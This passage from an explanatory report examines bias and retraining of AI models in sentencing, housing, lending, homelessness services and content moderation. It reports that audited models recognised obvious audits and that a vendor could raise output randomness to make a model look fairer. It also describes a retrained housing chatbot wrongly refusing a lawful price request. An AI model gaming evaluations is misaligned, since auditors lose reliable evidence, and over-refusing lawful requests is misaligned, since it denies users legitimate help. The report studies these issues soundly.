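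The conflict does not explain every gap in error rates. PATTERN's false positive rate on the general scale was 41% for Black men and 19% for white men, with base rates of 50% and 43%. If its PPV and TPR for Black men had matched those for white men (0.72 and 0.63), the formula would give a false positive rate of about 25% for Black men. Different base rates therefore explain only part of the gap. The rest arose because, among men who had a new arrest, PATTERN flagged a larger share of Black men than of white men, and because its flags were right less often for Black men.

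The base rates may also be wrong. In the earlier example of unequal policing, both groups committed crimes at the same rate, so accurate records of offending would remove the conflict.

### Can retraining reduce biased reasoning?

A language model can reason through the same case many times and reach different answers. Taking the majority answer often improves accuracy, but it does not help with bias if most attempts rely on the same stereotype. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) retrained a small open model to score each step of the reasoning for fairness. Attempts with biased reasoning then count for less in the final vote, and the model that makes the predictions stays unchanged.

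To train the scorer, they had four Llama models answer 4,395 questions from BBQ, the set of questions that tests for stereotypes. This produced 255,000 reasoning steps. GPT-4o-mini labelled about 53,500 of them as biased and the rest as unbiased. On a sample of 100 steps, it agreed with human labels 75% of the time, while people agreed with one another 88% of the time. The researchers then trained Llama-3.2-1B to predict the labels by minimising

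$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{(z,y)}\big[\,y\log\sigma(f(z))+(1-y)\log(1-\sigma(f(z)))\,\big]$$

where $z$ is a reasoning step, $y$ is 1 for an unbiased step and 0 for a biased one, and $f(z)$ is the model's score, which $\sigma$ converts to a number between 0 and 1. The loss is small when unbiased steps score near 1 and biased steps near 0.

For a new case, the predicting model reasons 32 times. The method averages the scores of the steps in attempt $k$ to get $r_k$, then gives the attempt the weight

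$$w_k=\frac{e^{r_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

The answer with the most total weight wins. The result is close to an ordinary majority vote when $\tau$ is large, but the attempts that look fairest dominate when it is small.

One test case was a 21-year-old Black defendant with no prior charges. One attempt treated race as neutral, predicted low risk and scored 0.93. Another cited race as a reason for predicting high risk and scored 0.70. With $\tau$ at 0.2, the fairer attempt counts about 3.2 times as much as the biased one. If 12 attempts were like the fairer one and 20 were like the biased one, a majority vote would label the defendant high risk, but the weighted vote would choose low risk by about 38 to 20.

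On the COMPAS data, this method reduced the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants by 25% to 75% without losing accuracy. A model used as the scorer without retraining did worse on both fairness and accuracy. Training the scorer on whether whole answers matched BBQ's answer key, instead of on GPT-4o-mini's labels for each step, widened the racial gaps. Hall and colleagues also applied their scorer to Mistral-7B, a model whose reasoning was not in the scorer's training data. The overall gap in error rates shrank compared with majority voting, but the gap in true positive rates grew.

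The scorer counts every step equally, whether or not the step affected the decision. In one failure case, an attempt that used race to reach a high-risk prediction scored 0.745, while one that mentioned a racial generalisation but based its prediction on other grounds scored 0.744. The scorer also judges only what the model writes, and Hall and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a model's written reasoning often does not reflect how it reached its answer. They expect the scorer to miss subtle bias.

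They also measured fairness only through error rates, using arrest records as the truth. When base rates differ between groups, bringing error rates closer together can make a high-risk prediction less reliable for one group than for another. They did not test for this, so a court could not tell from their results whether high-risk predictions were equally reliable across groups.

### Does preference training remove prejudice about dialect?

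In the dialect experiments by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, preference training reduced openly racist statements but not prejudice against African American English. In simulated trials, models were still more likely to convict speakers of the dialect and to sentence them to death.

One likely reason is that people who compare answers can easily reject a racial insult, but they can recognize a harsh verdict as biased only if they also see the verdict for a similar defendant. A fairness scorer would have the same difficulty if the reasoning never mentioned race. Training the model to give the same verdict for matched statements in both dialects might work better. Poulain and colleagues used a similar method to make medical answers more consistent, but they did not test it on dialect or verdicts.

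### Are newer language models fairer judges?

Newer models are not clearly fairer in simulated sentencing. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on Chinese criminal cases. The study started with 1,100 court documents and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or wealth or whether the trial was public, to create 177,100 versions. It left out cases where the detail could legally affect the sentence. For example, a defendant's occupation can be relevant to a charge of accepting bribes.

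With the models' randomness set to its minimum, changing such a detail altered the sentence in more than 15% of documents on average. Fourteen of the 15 models tested at that setting showed more significant biases than chance would explain. Newer and larger models were no less biased. The study did not test English dialects, so it cannot show whether dialect prejudice has faded.

Many of the biases resembled those earlier research had found in human judges. When a defendant's sex or household registration affected the sentence, the models were generally more lenient towards women and harsher towards rural defendants. Some models also responded to sexual orientation, which Chinese court documents seldom mention, so court records cannot be the only source of bias.

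Models whose sentences were closer to the real ones were also more biased. Retraining a model to match past sentences might therefore make it more accurate but less fair. This is only a correlation among models that had not been retrained for the task, so it does not prove that retraining would have that effect. The models were also inaccurate, and their sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average.

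Testers should also be careful with randomness in a model's outputs. When *LLMs on Trial* increased it, the models became less consistent but showed fewer significant biases, probably because random variation hid them. A vendor could therefore increase randomness to make a model look fairer without reducing its bias.

*Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) compared how well three language models, COMPAS and people recruited online predicted whether 1,000 defendants from the COMPAS data would reoffend within two years. The language models were no more accurate than the people, and the best of them were almost as accurate as COMPAS. But the language models predicted reoffending more often than the records showed, and the size of this error differed between racial groups. People and COMPAS came much closer to the recorded rate.

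Adding a photograph also changed the language models' predictions, and a blank placeholder image had much the same effect. An instruction to ignore race and treat discrimination as illegal often helped GPT-4o, but it made Llama 3.2 predict far fewer new offences and lowered its accuracy. The same instruction made Mistral NeMo more accurate for white defendants and less accurate for Black ones. A court could not assume that a safeguard tested on one model would work on another.

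Mallari and colleagues knew of no language model used to predict reoffending outside academic papers. COMPAS and PATTERN affect real defendants and prisoners, but their results are weak evidence of how a retrained language model would perform. The laboratory studies did not measure what happens when a judge or prison officer acts on a model's advice.

### Should courts and prisons use these models at all?

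The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and its partners told NTIA that nobody should use biased AI, and that agencies should withdraw a system if they cannot reduce its risks to an acceptable level. Mallari and colleagues similarly conclude that language models are the wrong tools for predicting reoffending. The case against using such systems is especially strong for bail and sentencing, where someone can lose their freedom because of a false positive and the records cannot show who would have offended.

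The main reply is that people are biased too, so removing the model does not make decisions fair. In *LLMs on Trial*, the models' sentencing biases often matched those of human judges. In the COMPAS comparison, telling people a defendant's race changed their predictions for Hispanic defendants by about 6%. Auditors can also test a model on thousands of altered cases, which they cannot do with a judge.

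That reply is a better reason to audit human decisions than to hand them to a language model. The models tested so far reproduced human biases and added errors of their own, including a tendency to overpredict reoffending. However, the human predictions in the COMPAS comparison came from online workers who read a short description of each defendant, and they are a poor substitute for judges. A fair test would compare judges' decisions with and without a model's advice and track the results for each group.

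Federal law requires the Bureau of Prisons to assess prisoners' risk, so dropping PATTERN would mean replacing it with another method, which could have the same problems. The Bureau can still limit the harm by changing the consequences of a score, as the Department of Justice did when it moved the cut-offs.

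## What has retraining shown in housing?

Retraining has taught small models to spot housing questions and answers that could break discrimination law, and to handle such questions more carefully. There is much less evidence that retraining makes decisions about people fairer. A Llama model retrained for finance still denied mortgage applications more often when they came from minority neighbourhoods. A model retrained to predict placements for homeless people was tested on too few women to show whether it treated them fairly.

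### Which housing harms could retraining fix?

SafeRent Solutions sells landlords scores for rental applicants. In 2022, two renters and a community organisation sued the company, alleging that its scores were disproportionately low for Black and Hispanic applicants who used housing vouchers. Cohen Milstein's *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a summary by the renters' lawyers, attributes the low scores to counting applicants' debts unrelated to rent and leaving out their vouchers, although housing authorities pay on average more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. At that rate, a tenant would pay about $405 of a $1,500 rent.

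SafeRent replied that landlords, not the company, made the final decision, Fortune (2024) reported. The judge let the Fair Housing Act claims proceed in July 2023 and approved a $2.275 million settlement in November 2024, so no court decided whether the scores were discriminatory. For five years, customers who want a score must certify that the applicant does not hold a voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024).

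Retraining on the same records would not have solved the problem the renters described, because a model cannot learn the effect of vouchers if its data omits them. The company would have to add vouchers to the data, along with records of whether voucher holders paid their share of the rent. But those records would cover only tenants landlords had accepted.

In a second case, a leasing chatbot told a renter, Liz Richardson, that the landlord would not accept her voucher. Open Communities (2024), a fair housing nonprofit near Chicago, then investigated and alleged that the same thing happened at more than 100 properties, and that most of the affected renters were Black. In a settlement, the defendants agreed not to reject applicants solely because of their source of income and to accept two years of monitoring.

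Open Communities alleged that the companies had programmed the chatbot to detect voucher holders and tell them of a blanket ban. If so, the landlord's policy was at fault, and a fairer model given the same instructions would have turned away the same people.

### Do language models steer people by race?

Steering means guiding people towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race or another protected characteristic. In *Racial Steering by Large Language Models*, Liu, So and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for housing advice in ten US cities 168,000 times, varying details such as race, family status and source of income. The model steered people by race and directed minority home seekers to neighbourhoods with fewer opportunities. When a request did not mention race, its recommendations were most like those it gave white people.

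The National Fair Housing Alliance's AI lab later tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Llama 3.1, in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026). The lab asked each model to recommend five postcodes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York to a buyer. Some prompts included the buyer's race, and some included preferences such as a short commute or a good area for a family. The lab then checked, for example, whether a model recommended postcodes with more Black residents more often to Black buyers.

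Adding preferences usually increased the number of models that steered buyers. When buyers in Chicago described a family's needs, GPT-4o and Claude recommended majority-Black areas on the South Side to Black buyers, many of them areas with low incomes and few opportunities. They mostly recommended the North Side to other buyers with the same needs. In cities other than Houston, preferences about budget and distance rarely led to steering. A test that mentions only race, or covers only one city, could therefore miss the problem.

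Newer models did much better at a narrower task. In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, Lo (2026) gave two GPT-5.6 models and Claude Opus 5 sets of 120 real New York listings and asked them to recommend homes for 150 invented renters. Of 48 planned comparisons between identities, 47 showed no significant difference, and the other slightly favoured voucher holders. Another 105 comparisons, of the neighbourhoods recommended, also showed no significant difference.

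These results do not show that newer models have stopped steering. The earlier models had to name areas from memory, while the models Lo tested chose from a fixed list. Lo warns that the result does not extend to open-ended searches.

The models also made poor recommendations to everyone. For 39% of recommendations, the same list contained a home that was cheaper, had a shorter commute and had at least as many bedrooms. That home typically cost $900 a month less. The 39% figure depends heavily on how many suitable homes are on the list, but the models recommended needlessly expensive homes in every version of the test. A search tool that does this can still pass a test of equal treatment, even though low-income renters cannot spare the extra rent.

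### Can a retrained classifier catch unlawful answers?

None of those audits retrained a model, but the property website Zillow retrained BERT to build a filter for housing chatbots, which it released as open source in May 2024 (Zillow, 2024). The filter labels text as compliant or non-compliant with fair housing and lending law. It can check a user's question before it reaches the chatbot and the chatbot's answer before it reaches the user.

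Zillow's *Navigating Fair Housing Guardrails in LLMs* (2024) explains why simpler methods were not enough. A chatbot instructed to refuse questions about protected groups also refused someone looking for an accessible home. A list of banned words that included "Indian" would block searches for Indian Wells, California. Such mistakes harm equity by denying help to people who already face barriers.

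In *FairHome*, Bagalkotkar, Karmakar and colleagues (2024) built a training dataset of the same name with about 75,000 examples. They started with real housing search queries, most of which were lawful, and used phrases and examples from legal experts to create unlawful versions. They then had a language model answer a sample of the queries. People labelled the answers to unlawful queries sentence by sentence, because a long reply can be acceptable except for one sentence.

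Whether a statement is labeled a violation depends on context. "Vouchers not accepted for this unit" counts as a violation, but "Can I afford this unit with a housing voucher?" does not. A wheelchair user can lawfully ask for a ground-floor bedroom, but a request for a home away from people with mental illness is unlawful.

The final test used 100 queries. The published rates fit a test with 50 violations and 50 lawful queries, which gives these counts:

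| Method | Violations caught | Lawful queries wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of banned phrases | 15 | 0 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 with an instruction | 19 | 0 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 with examples in the prompt | 30 | 7 | 0.69 |
| Mistral Large with examples in the prompt | 39 | 4 | 0.84 |
| Zillow's classifier | 42 | 0 | 0.91 |

The classifier did best, but it caught only three more violations than Mistral Large, a general model from 2024. With so few queries, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. It wrongly flagged none of the 50 lawful queries, but a filter with a 5% error rate on such queries would still have about an 8% chance of doing the same. On a website where nearly all questions are lawful, a 5% error rate would produce far more false alarms than correct flags.

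A filter that reads one conversation at a time cannot detect every kind of steering. Suppose a chatbot recommends the South Side to one family and the North Side to another with the same needs. Each answer looks lawful by itself, and only comparing the two reveals the steering. Deployers therefore need counterfactual tests as well as a filter.

### Can retraining make the chatbot itself comply?

Zillow and the University at Buffalo also retrained a chatbot to handle these questions without a separate filter. Madani, Bagalkotkar and colleagues (2024), in *A Recipe For Building a Compliant Real Estate Chatbot*, used LoRA to train Llama-3-8B on 16,610 general housing questions, 7,162 questions that could lead to unlawful answers and 1,716 longer conversations. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and for the risky questions it had to explain the legal problem and then help lawfully where possible. For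 example, when a user asks for neighbourhoods near the beach that suit a Christian, the retrained model declines to choose by religion but suggests areas near the beach.

Zillow's lawyers wrote 60 short conversations designed to provoke unlawful answers. The researchers tested helpfulness with 239 sets of questions from people at a seminar for first-time buyers. GPT-4o compared the retrained model's answers with those of other models.

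| Compared with | Safer | Tie | Less safe | More helpful | Tie | Less helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B | 85% | 15% | 0% | 54% | 31% | 15% |
| Llama-3-70B | 72% | 26% | 2% | 29% | 52% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 45% | 7% | 13% | 48% | 39% |

This is good evidence that retraining can teach a small model to follow a particular area of law without making it less useful for ordinary questions. GPT-4o judged a model trained on GPT-4o's own answers, which could have biased the results in that model's favour, but its safety verdicts closely matched those of four human reviewers, including two legal experts.

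The tests do not measure how often the chatbot refuses lawful questions that mention disability, religion or vouchers. This is a concern because GPT-4o had to treat every risky question in the training data as a violation. In one example, a user asks for a mostly white neighbourhood in Seattle, and the chatbot suggests areas by other criteria. The user then asks for homes under $500,000, and the chatbot calls that request non-compliant too. The GPT-4o judge still preferred the chatbot's answers. Adding lawful questions about protected groups to the training data, with direct and helpful answers, might reduce such mistakes.

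The researchers tested compliance with housing and lending law but did not test refusals in general. A deployer would still need to check whether the retrained model had become more willing to help with fraud or other crimes.

### Does financial retraining make mortgage decisions fairer?

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a neighbourhood's racial makeup affects a model's mortgage decisions. They took 8,373 real applications that lenders had denied, all from minority neighbourhoods in five states. For each one, they made a second version that kept the applicant and loan but changed the neighbourhood to a mostly white one with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. The models then approved or denied each version and chose from nine standard reasons for any denial.

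Two of the four models can be used to compare general and financial training. Llama-Open-Finance-8B is a version of Llama 3.1 that its developer retrained for finance and business. The table shows how much more often each model denied the minority-neighbourhood version, averaged over 15 combinations of state and racial group. For cases where a model denied both versions, the last three rows count the combinations in which it gave a reason significantly more often for the minority neighbourhood.

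| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in denial rates | 12.0 points | 8.8 points |
| Gap when told to ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 points | 8.2 points |
| Gap when told to act as a fair lending examiner | 14.1 points | 9.7 points |
| "Collateral" given more often | 13 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| "Credit history" given more often | 0 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| "Insufficient cash" given more often | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

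The finance model had a smaller gap in its decisions but new gaps in the reasons it gave for denials. When it denied both the Hispanic-neighbourhood and white-neighbourhood versions of a New York application, it cited insufficient cash for 35.3% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions and 18.0% of the white-neighbourhood versions. The applications contained no information about savings or credit history, so the model had no basis for citing either. An applicant who trusts the stated reason may spend months fixing a problem they never had.

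The comparison cannot prove that financial retraining caused these differences, because the two models may also differ in their chat and safety training. The developer also did not retrain the model to make fair lending decisions. The result is a reason not to assume that a model with specialist knowledge will be fairer, and to audit explanations as well as decisions.

The test probably also exaggerates the risk in a real lending system. The prompt stated the percentage of minority residents, which a lender could leave out, and omitted credit scores and savings, which lenders normally consider. With less financial information, a model may rely more on the neighbourhood. Agarwal and colleagues used a chat format that the models had not learned in training, which may have made the instructions to be fair less effective.

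Other audits show that results depend heavily on the audit's design. In an earlier test by Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), models recommended denying more loans to Black applicants than to otherwise identical white ones, but an instruction to be unbiased removed that gap. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) changed only applicants' names in tests of hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons across five models showed a significant difference. But the models nearly always identified an obvious audit as one, and they favoured whichever candidate came first, an effect as large as any demographic one. A lender should therefore test a retrained model with the same forms and instructions it will use for real applicants.

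### Can a model fairly predict who will find housing?

*Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* describes an experiment with a nonprofit that sends outreach workers to people living on the street. Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou had records of 471 clients whom the workers saw at least once a month from 2019 to 2021. The task was to predict the best placement each person reached by 2021: still on the street, a temporary place such as a hospital, a shelter or transitional housing, or permanent supportive housing.

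The researchers turned each client's details, such as age range, gender, race and earlier placements, into a written description. In some versions they added a language model's summary of the outreach workers' case notes. They used 75% of the data for training, 10% for adjusting the model and 15% for testing.

To apply equality of opportunity to four outcomes, they calculated a gap for each outcome $c$ and group $g$:

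$$d(c,g)=\big|\Pr(\hat Y=c\mid Y=c,\,A=g)-\Pr(\hat Y=c\mid Y=c)\big|$$

The first term is the share of people in the group who had that outcome and whose outcome the model predicted correctly, out of all those in the group who had it. The second is the same share for all clients. If the model correctly identified 60% of all clients who stayed on the street but 40% of the women who did, the gap for women would be 0.20. The table gives the mean and largest gaps for Llama with 70 billion weights and for a random forest, a conventional method that combines many decision trees.

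| Model | Accuracy | Mean gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before retraining | 23.2% | 0.012 | 0.112 |
| Retrained | 70.2% | 0.071 | 0.209 |
| Retrained, with casenote summaries | 68.6% | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| Retrained, with the strongest predictor emphasised | 69.7% | 0.042 | 0.157 |
| Retrained, with both | 68.6% | 0.060 | 0.470 |
| Random forest | 61.2% | 0.071 | 0.174 |

Retraining tripled Llama's accuracy but made its mean gap about six times as large. Adding summaries seemed to remove most of that increase with almost no loss of accuracy. The strongest predictor was the best placement a person had reached before 2019, which partly reflects past inequality in access to housing. Emphasising this predictor in the prompt while also adding the summaries raised the largest gap to 0.470.

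The small gap before retraining is not a sign of fairness, because Llama's accuracy was below the 25% expected from random guessing. Even a model that predicted "shelter" for everybody would have a gap of zero. The random forest is a better comparison, and its mean gap was the same as the retrained model's. The mean gap in statistical parity stayed between 0.020 and 0.034 for all the models in the table.

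The test set is too small to support firm conclusions about fairness. It contained about 71 people, and since the data had roughly four men for every woman, only about 14 of them would have been women. If those women were spread evenly over the four outcomes, each outcome would have three or four, and one different prediction would change a rate by 25 to 33 percentage points. The gap of 0.470 could even come from a single person, if she was the only woman with an outcome and the model missed her but identified 47% of everyone with that outcome.

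The apparent benefit of the summaries is just as fragile. The published means seem to average over five groups (men, women, and white, Black and other clients) as well as four outcomes. If so, changing the predictions for three or four women could account for the whole drop from 0.071 to 0.021. The retrained models with and without summaries differ in accuracy by about one person's prediction.

The evidence that retraining improved accuracy is much stronger, because a rise from 23% to 70% is too large for a few people to explain. Most versions of the model placed women correctly less often than men, which is some reason for concern, but the study cannot establish how large that difference is or whether summaries reduce it. The researchers tried other remedies, including removing race and gender from the prompt and generating artificial records of women to make the data more balanced, but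 none consistently improved accuracy or fairness. Their casenotes were short and heavily redacted, so longer notes might introduce biases that these did not.

The nonprofit could learn more from the same records by dividing the clients into five parts and retraining five times, each time testing on the part left out. The results would then include every client once. About 94 of them would be women, or about 23 per outcome if evenly spread, so one prediction would change a rate by about 4 points.

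A larger test would still not show whether the model identified the people who most needed housing, because the records show where people were placed, and discrimination by landlords may have affected those placements. An agency that gave priority to the people most likely to reach permanent housing could repeat that discrimination. If it instead offered extra help to those likely to remain on the street, the most harmful mistake would be to predict a shelter place for someone who never gets one.

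## How do online platforms use retrained models, and how are such models abused?

Online platforms use retrained models mainly for content moderation, or finding posts that break their rules. Retraining on a few thousand labelled posts can help a small model catch much more abuse than a general one, including in languages that have little training data. It often also makes the model flag more harmless posts, sometimes ones written by the people it should protect. Abusers also retrain open image models, which produce most AI-made sexual abuse imagery, according to NTIA.

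Moderation operates on a much larger scale than grading essays or screening tenants. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) draws on all 375 million public tweets from a single day in September 2022. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of them would make about 3.75 million mistakes in one day. Abusers also change their wording to get past filters, and the people they target may never have used the model or even the platform.

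### How does a model learn a platform's rules?

Platforms have traditionally trained a classifier on thousands of posts that people have marked as allowed or forbidden. The training data contains these decisions but not the written policy, so the classifier has to infer the rules, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. When the policy changes, the platform has to retrain the classifier.

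Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are ready-made general safety classifiers, built by retraining open models to separate safe text from unsafe text. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists Llama 2 with 7 billion weights as the base model for the first Llama Guard, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion for the third, and Gemma 2 with 2 to 27 billion for ShieldGemma. Meta trained Llama Guard on a mix of ordinary and adversarial examples, according to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026). It checks both users' questions to a chatbot and the chatbot's answers, and a deployer can add its own policy to the prompt. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) found that these classifiers detect hateful and toxic text well but often miss stereotypes about groups.

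A platform can instead retrain a model on one community's decisions. Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *SLM-Mod*, did this for 15 large Reddit communities, where volunteer moderators enforce each community's rules. For each community, they took 5,000 comments that moderators had removed in 2016 and 2017 and 5,000 they had left up. They used LoRA to train Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, each with fewer than 15 billion weights, on 8,000 of those comments and tested them on the rest.

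The table compares the best retrained model with GPT-4o, which had the community's rules in its prompt. The last two rows estimate the results for 10,000 comments, assuming the error rates stay the same and 500 of the comments break the rules, which is close to the real share on popular communities.

| | Retrained Mistral-NeMo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the balanced test | 77.9% | 65.8% |
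| Rule-breaking comments caught | 77.7% | 44.7% |
| Caught among 10,000 comments | about 390 | about 220 |
| Harmless comments flagged | about 2,090 | about 1,240 |

Zhan and colleagues suggest using small retrained models to find comments for human review and large models to remove comments automatically. They favor large models for removal because these had higher precision on the balanced test. At realistic rates of violations, however, GPT-4o loses that advantage. About five in six of the comments flagged by either model would be harmless, so neither should remove comments on its own. The retrained model is more useful to human moderators because it finds many more of the real violations.

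Retraining worked much better for some communities than others. Average accuracy was 91% on r/changemyview, a debating forum, but only 60% on r/AskReddit. Models trained on several other communities did better on r/AskReddit than its own model, perhaps because that forum's moderators made less consistent decisions. A new community with no past decisions could therefore start with a model trained on another community.

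Open weights also protect moderators from unexpected changes, because moderators who run their own model decide when to replace it. The share of rule-breaking comments that GPT-4o caught fell from 55.7% to 44.7% between its May and August 2024 versions.

### Can a model read the policy instead?

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models with about 20 billion and 120 billion weights. A platform gives the model its written policy along with a post, and the model reasons about whether the post breaks the policy. The platform can change its rules by editing the policy text. It does not have to retrain the model, because OpenAI has already retrained it to apply policies in general.

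That training improved accuracy on a test reported in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). The test counted an answer as correct only if the model applied several policies to a text without a mistake. The larger model got 46.3% right, compared with 32.5% for the version without this training. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better. The reasoning is also slow and takes a lot of computing, so OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose which content needs it. In some of its launches, a related internal tool still accounted for as much as 16% of all computing.

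A classifier can score well on a safety benchmark and still do poorly on ordinary posts. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes an open classifier with 3 billion weights, trained on about 54 million examples, that answers yes-or-no questions about a platform's rules. It scored 91.3% on its developers' test of how well it adapts to different policies. But *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results on posts from the social network Bluesky.

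They compared Shieldstral and Llama Guard 4 with the general models behind them on two sets of 1,000 posts. The first set was random, and human reviewers judged 2.7% of the posts unsafe. The second came from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities, and the reviewers found nothing unsafe in it.

| Model and policy | Random posts flagged | Share of those flags that were right | Unsafe random posts caught | Organisations' posts flagged |
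|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own categories | 11.5% | 9% | 42% | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 7.5% | 16% | 50% | 4.5% |
| Llama 4, Bluesky's policy | 6.7% | 30% | 83% | 2.0% |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's policy | 34.2% | 7% | 96% | 7.3% |
| Mistral, Bluesky's policy | 9.7% | 22% | 88% | 1.6% |

Each safety classifier was less precise than its general counterpart. Llama Guard also missed more unsafe posts, even with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. The random set had only about 27 unsafe posts, so small differences in the share caught mean little, but there were enough false alarms to take seriously. These results are evidence against using a model retrained for a different job. Majumdar and colleagues did not test retraining on a platform's own decisions, so the results do not count against that approach.

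### Whose harmless posts get removed?

A moderation model can fail a group by removing its members' harmless posts or by leaving up posts that abuse them. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, showed how training data can cause wrongful removals. They studied two widely used collections of tweets that paid online workers had labelled for hate and abuse. In both, tweets in African American English were more likely to be given labels such as "offensive" or "abusive".

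Classifiers trained on these labels learned the same pattern, an example of label bias. One wrongly flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English more typical of white users. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for African American English (94.3% against 87.5%), probably because so many of those tweets were labeled offensive that predicting "offensive" was usually counted as correct. The true gap in wrongly flagged tweets may be larger, because the test used the same kind of labels.

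Better instructions for the people who label posts can reduce the problem. When Sap and colleagues asked workers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, 42.5% of answers were yes. When they told workers which dialect a tweet was probably in and asked them to consider its author's likely race, the share fell to 33.1%. They did not train a classifier on the new labels, so it is unclear how much of the gap in flagging this would remove.

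Who labels the training data also matters. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on moderation, describes a 2022 experiment in which people who held more racist views tended to overlook the toxicity of anti-Black language, yet more often judged African American English to be toxic. A model trained on their labels could therefore wrongly remove Black users' posts while leaving abuse of them online.

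The bias persists in tools that people still use. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a popular open toxicity classifier, and found that it scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as Standard American English on average. Its scores for "identity hate" were 8.8 times as high. A platform that removes everything above a single cut-off score would therefore remove a larger share of posts in African American English, even though the rule looks neutral.

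Some remedies reduce bias without changing the moderation model. The fairness scorer that Hall and colleagues tested on predictions of reoffending also reduced gaps in moderation errors involving religion and sexual orientation by up to 40%, with no loss of accuracy.

### Whose abuse stays online?

Languages with little training data are more likely to have the opposite problem. In *ALTO*, Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026) worked with civil society groups in Jordan, French-speaking West Africa and Kenya to collect online abuse of women in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili. Women from each region labelled 3,022 posts. The researchers then retrained small classifiers on part of this data and some older datasets, and compared them with gpt-oss-safeguard.

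This test directly compares retraining with using a model that reads a policy. The table shows the share of abusive posts each model caught and the share of harmless posts about women or gender it wrongly flagged.

| Model | Arabic, caught / wrongly flagged | French, caught / wrongly flagged | Swahili, caught / wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 62% / 12% | 68% / 54% | 39% / 19% |
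| Retrained, one language each | 80% / 23% | 79% / 45% | 78% / 66% |
| Retrained, all three languages | 84% / 59% | 88% / 79% | 82% / 75% |

The retrained classifiers caught more abuse in every language, with fewer than 10,000 training posts in total. For French, the single-language classifier also wrongly flagged fewer harmless posts about women or gender. The Swahili classifier caught twice as much abuse as gpt-oss-safeguard, but it wrongly flagged more than three times as many of these harmless posts. F1, the usual score combining precision and recall, rose in all three languages, so a platform that looked only at F1 would miss the increase in wrongly flagged Swahili posts.

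These false alarms can silence women talking about their own lives. In one French post, a woman wrote that a man had taken her for an "easy girl" and shot himself in the foot. The retrained models flagged the post, apparently because it contained a slang term that women also use about themselves. A platform could add more posts like hers to the training data, labelled as harmless, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether this would help.

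The test also makes moderation look easier than it is, because about 42% of the posts were abusive. In older French datasets, where only about 3% of posts were abusive, 36% of the single-language classifier's flags were correct, compared with 20% for gpt-oss-safeguard.

Local training data has helped elsewhere. *LionGuard 2* (2025) presents a small classifier for Singapore, where people often mix English, Chinese and Malay in one sentence. The classifier had higher F1 scores than commercial and open alternatives across 17 datasets. In *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) wrote short test cases in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese to find out what models get wrong. Models had particular trouble with slang and with posts that quote hate speech to oppose it. A platform could use cases like these to check whether retraining has made its model flag posts just for containing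 offensive words.

### How much can a better model achieve?

Even a good classifier needs people to act on its results. Tonneau and colleagues had native speakers label 540,000 of the tweets they collected. Five months later, about 80% of the hateful ones were still online. Twitter had removed hateful tweets hardly more often than others, and it was no more likely to remove hateful tweets that were violent or popular.

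None of the tested models could reliably separate hate from merely offensive language. But the classifiers ranked tweets well, and about half of the hateful ones were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Only 0.29% of tweets were hateful, so in a million tweets, reviewers who read the 32,000 with the highest scores would find about 1,450 hateful ones, or one in 22. If they picked tweets at random, about one in 345 would be hateful.

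With the number of moderators that Twitter reported, this method would prevent only about a quarter of exposure to hate, averaged over six languages. Users of English, French and German would get meaningful protection, while users of Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would get almost none. Retraining a model for Arabic would help less if nobody who reads Arabic reviews the posts it finds. Money is probably not the main obstacle, since preventing 80% of exposure in English would cost an estimated 1.3% of the company's annual revenue.

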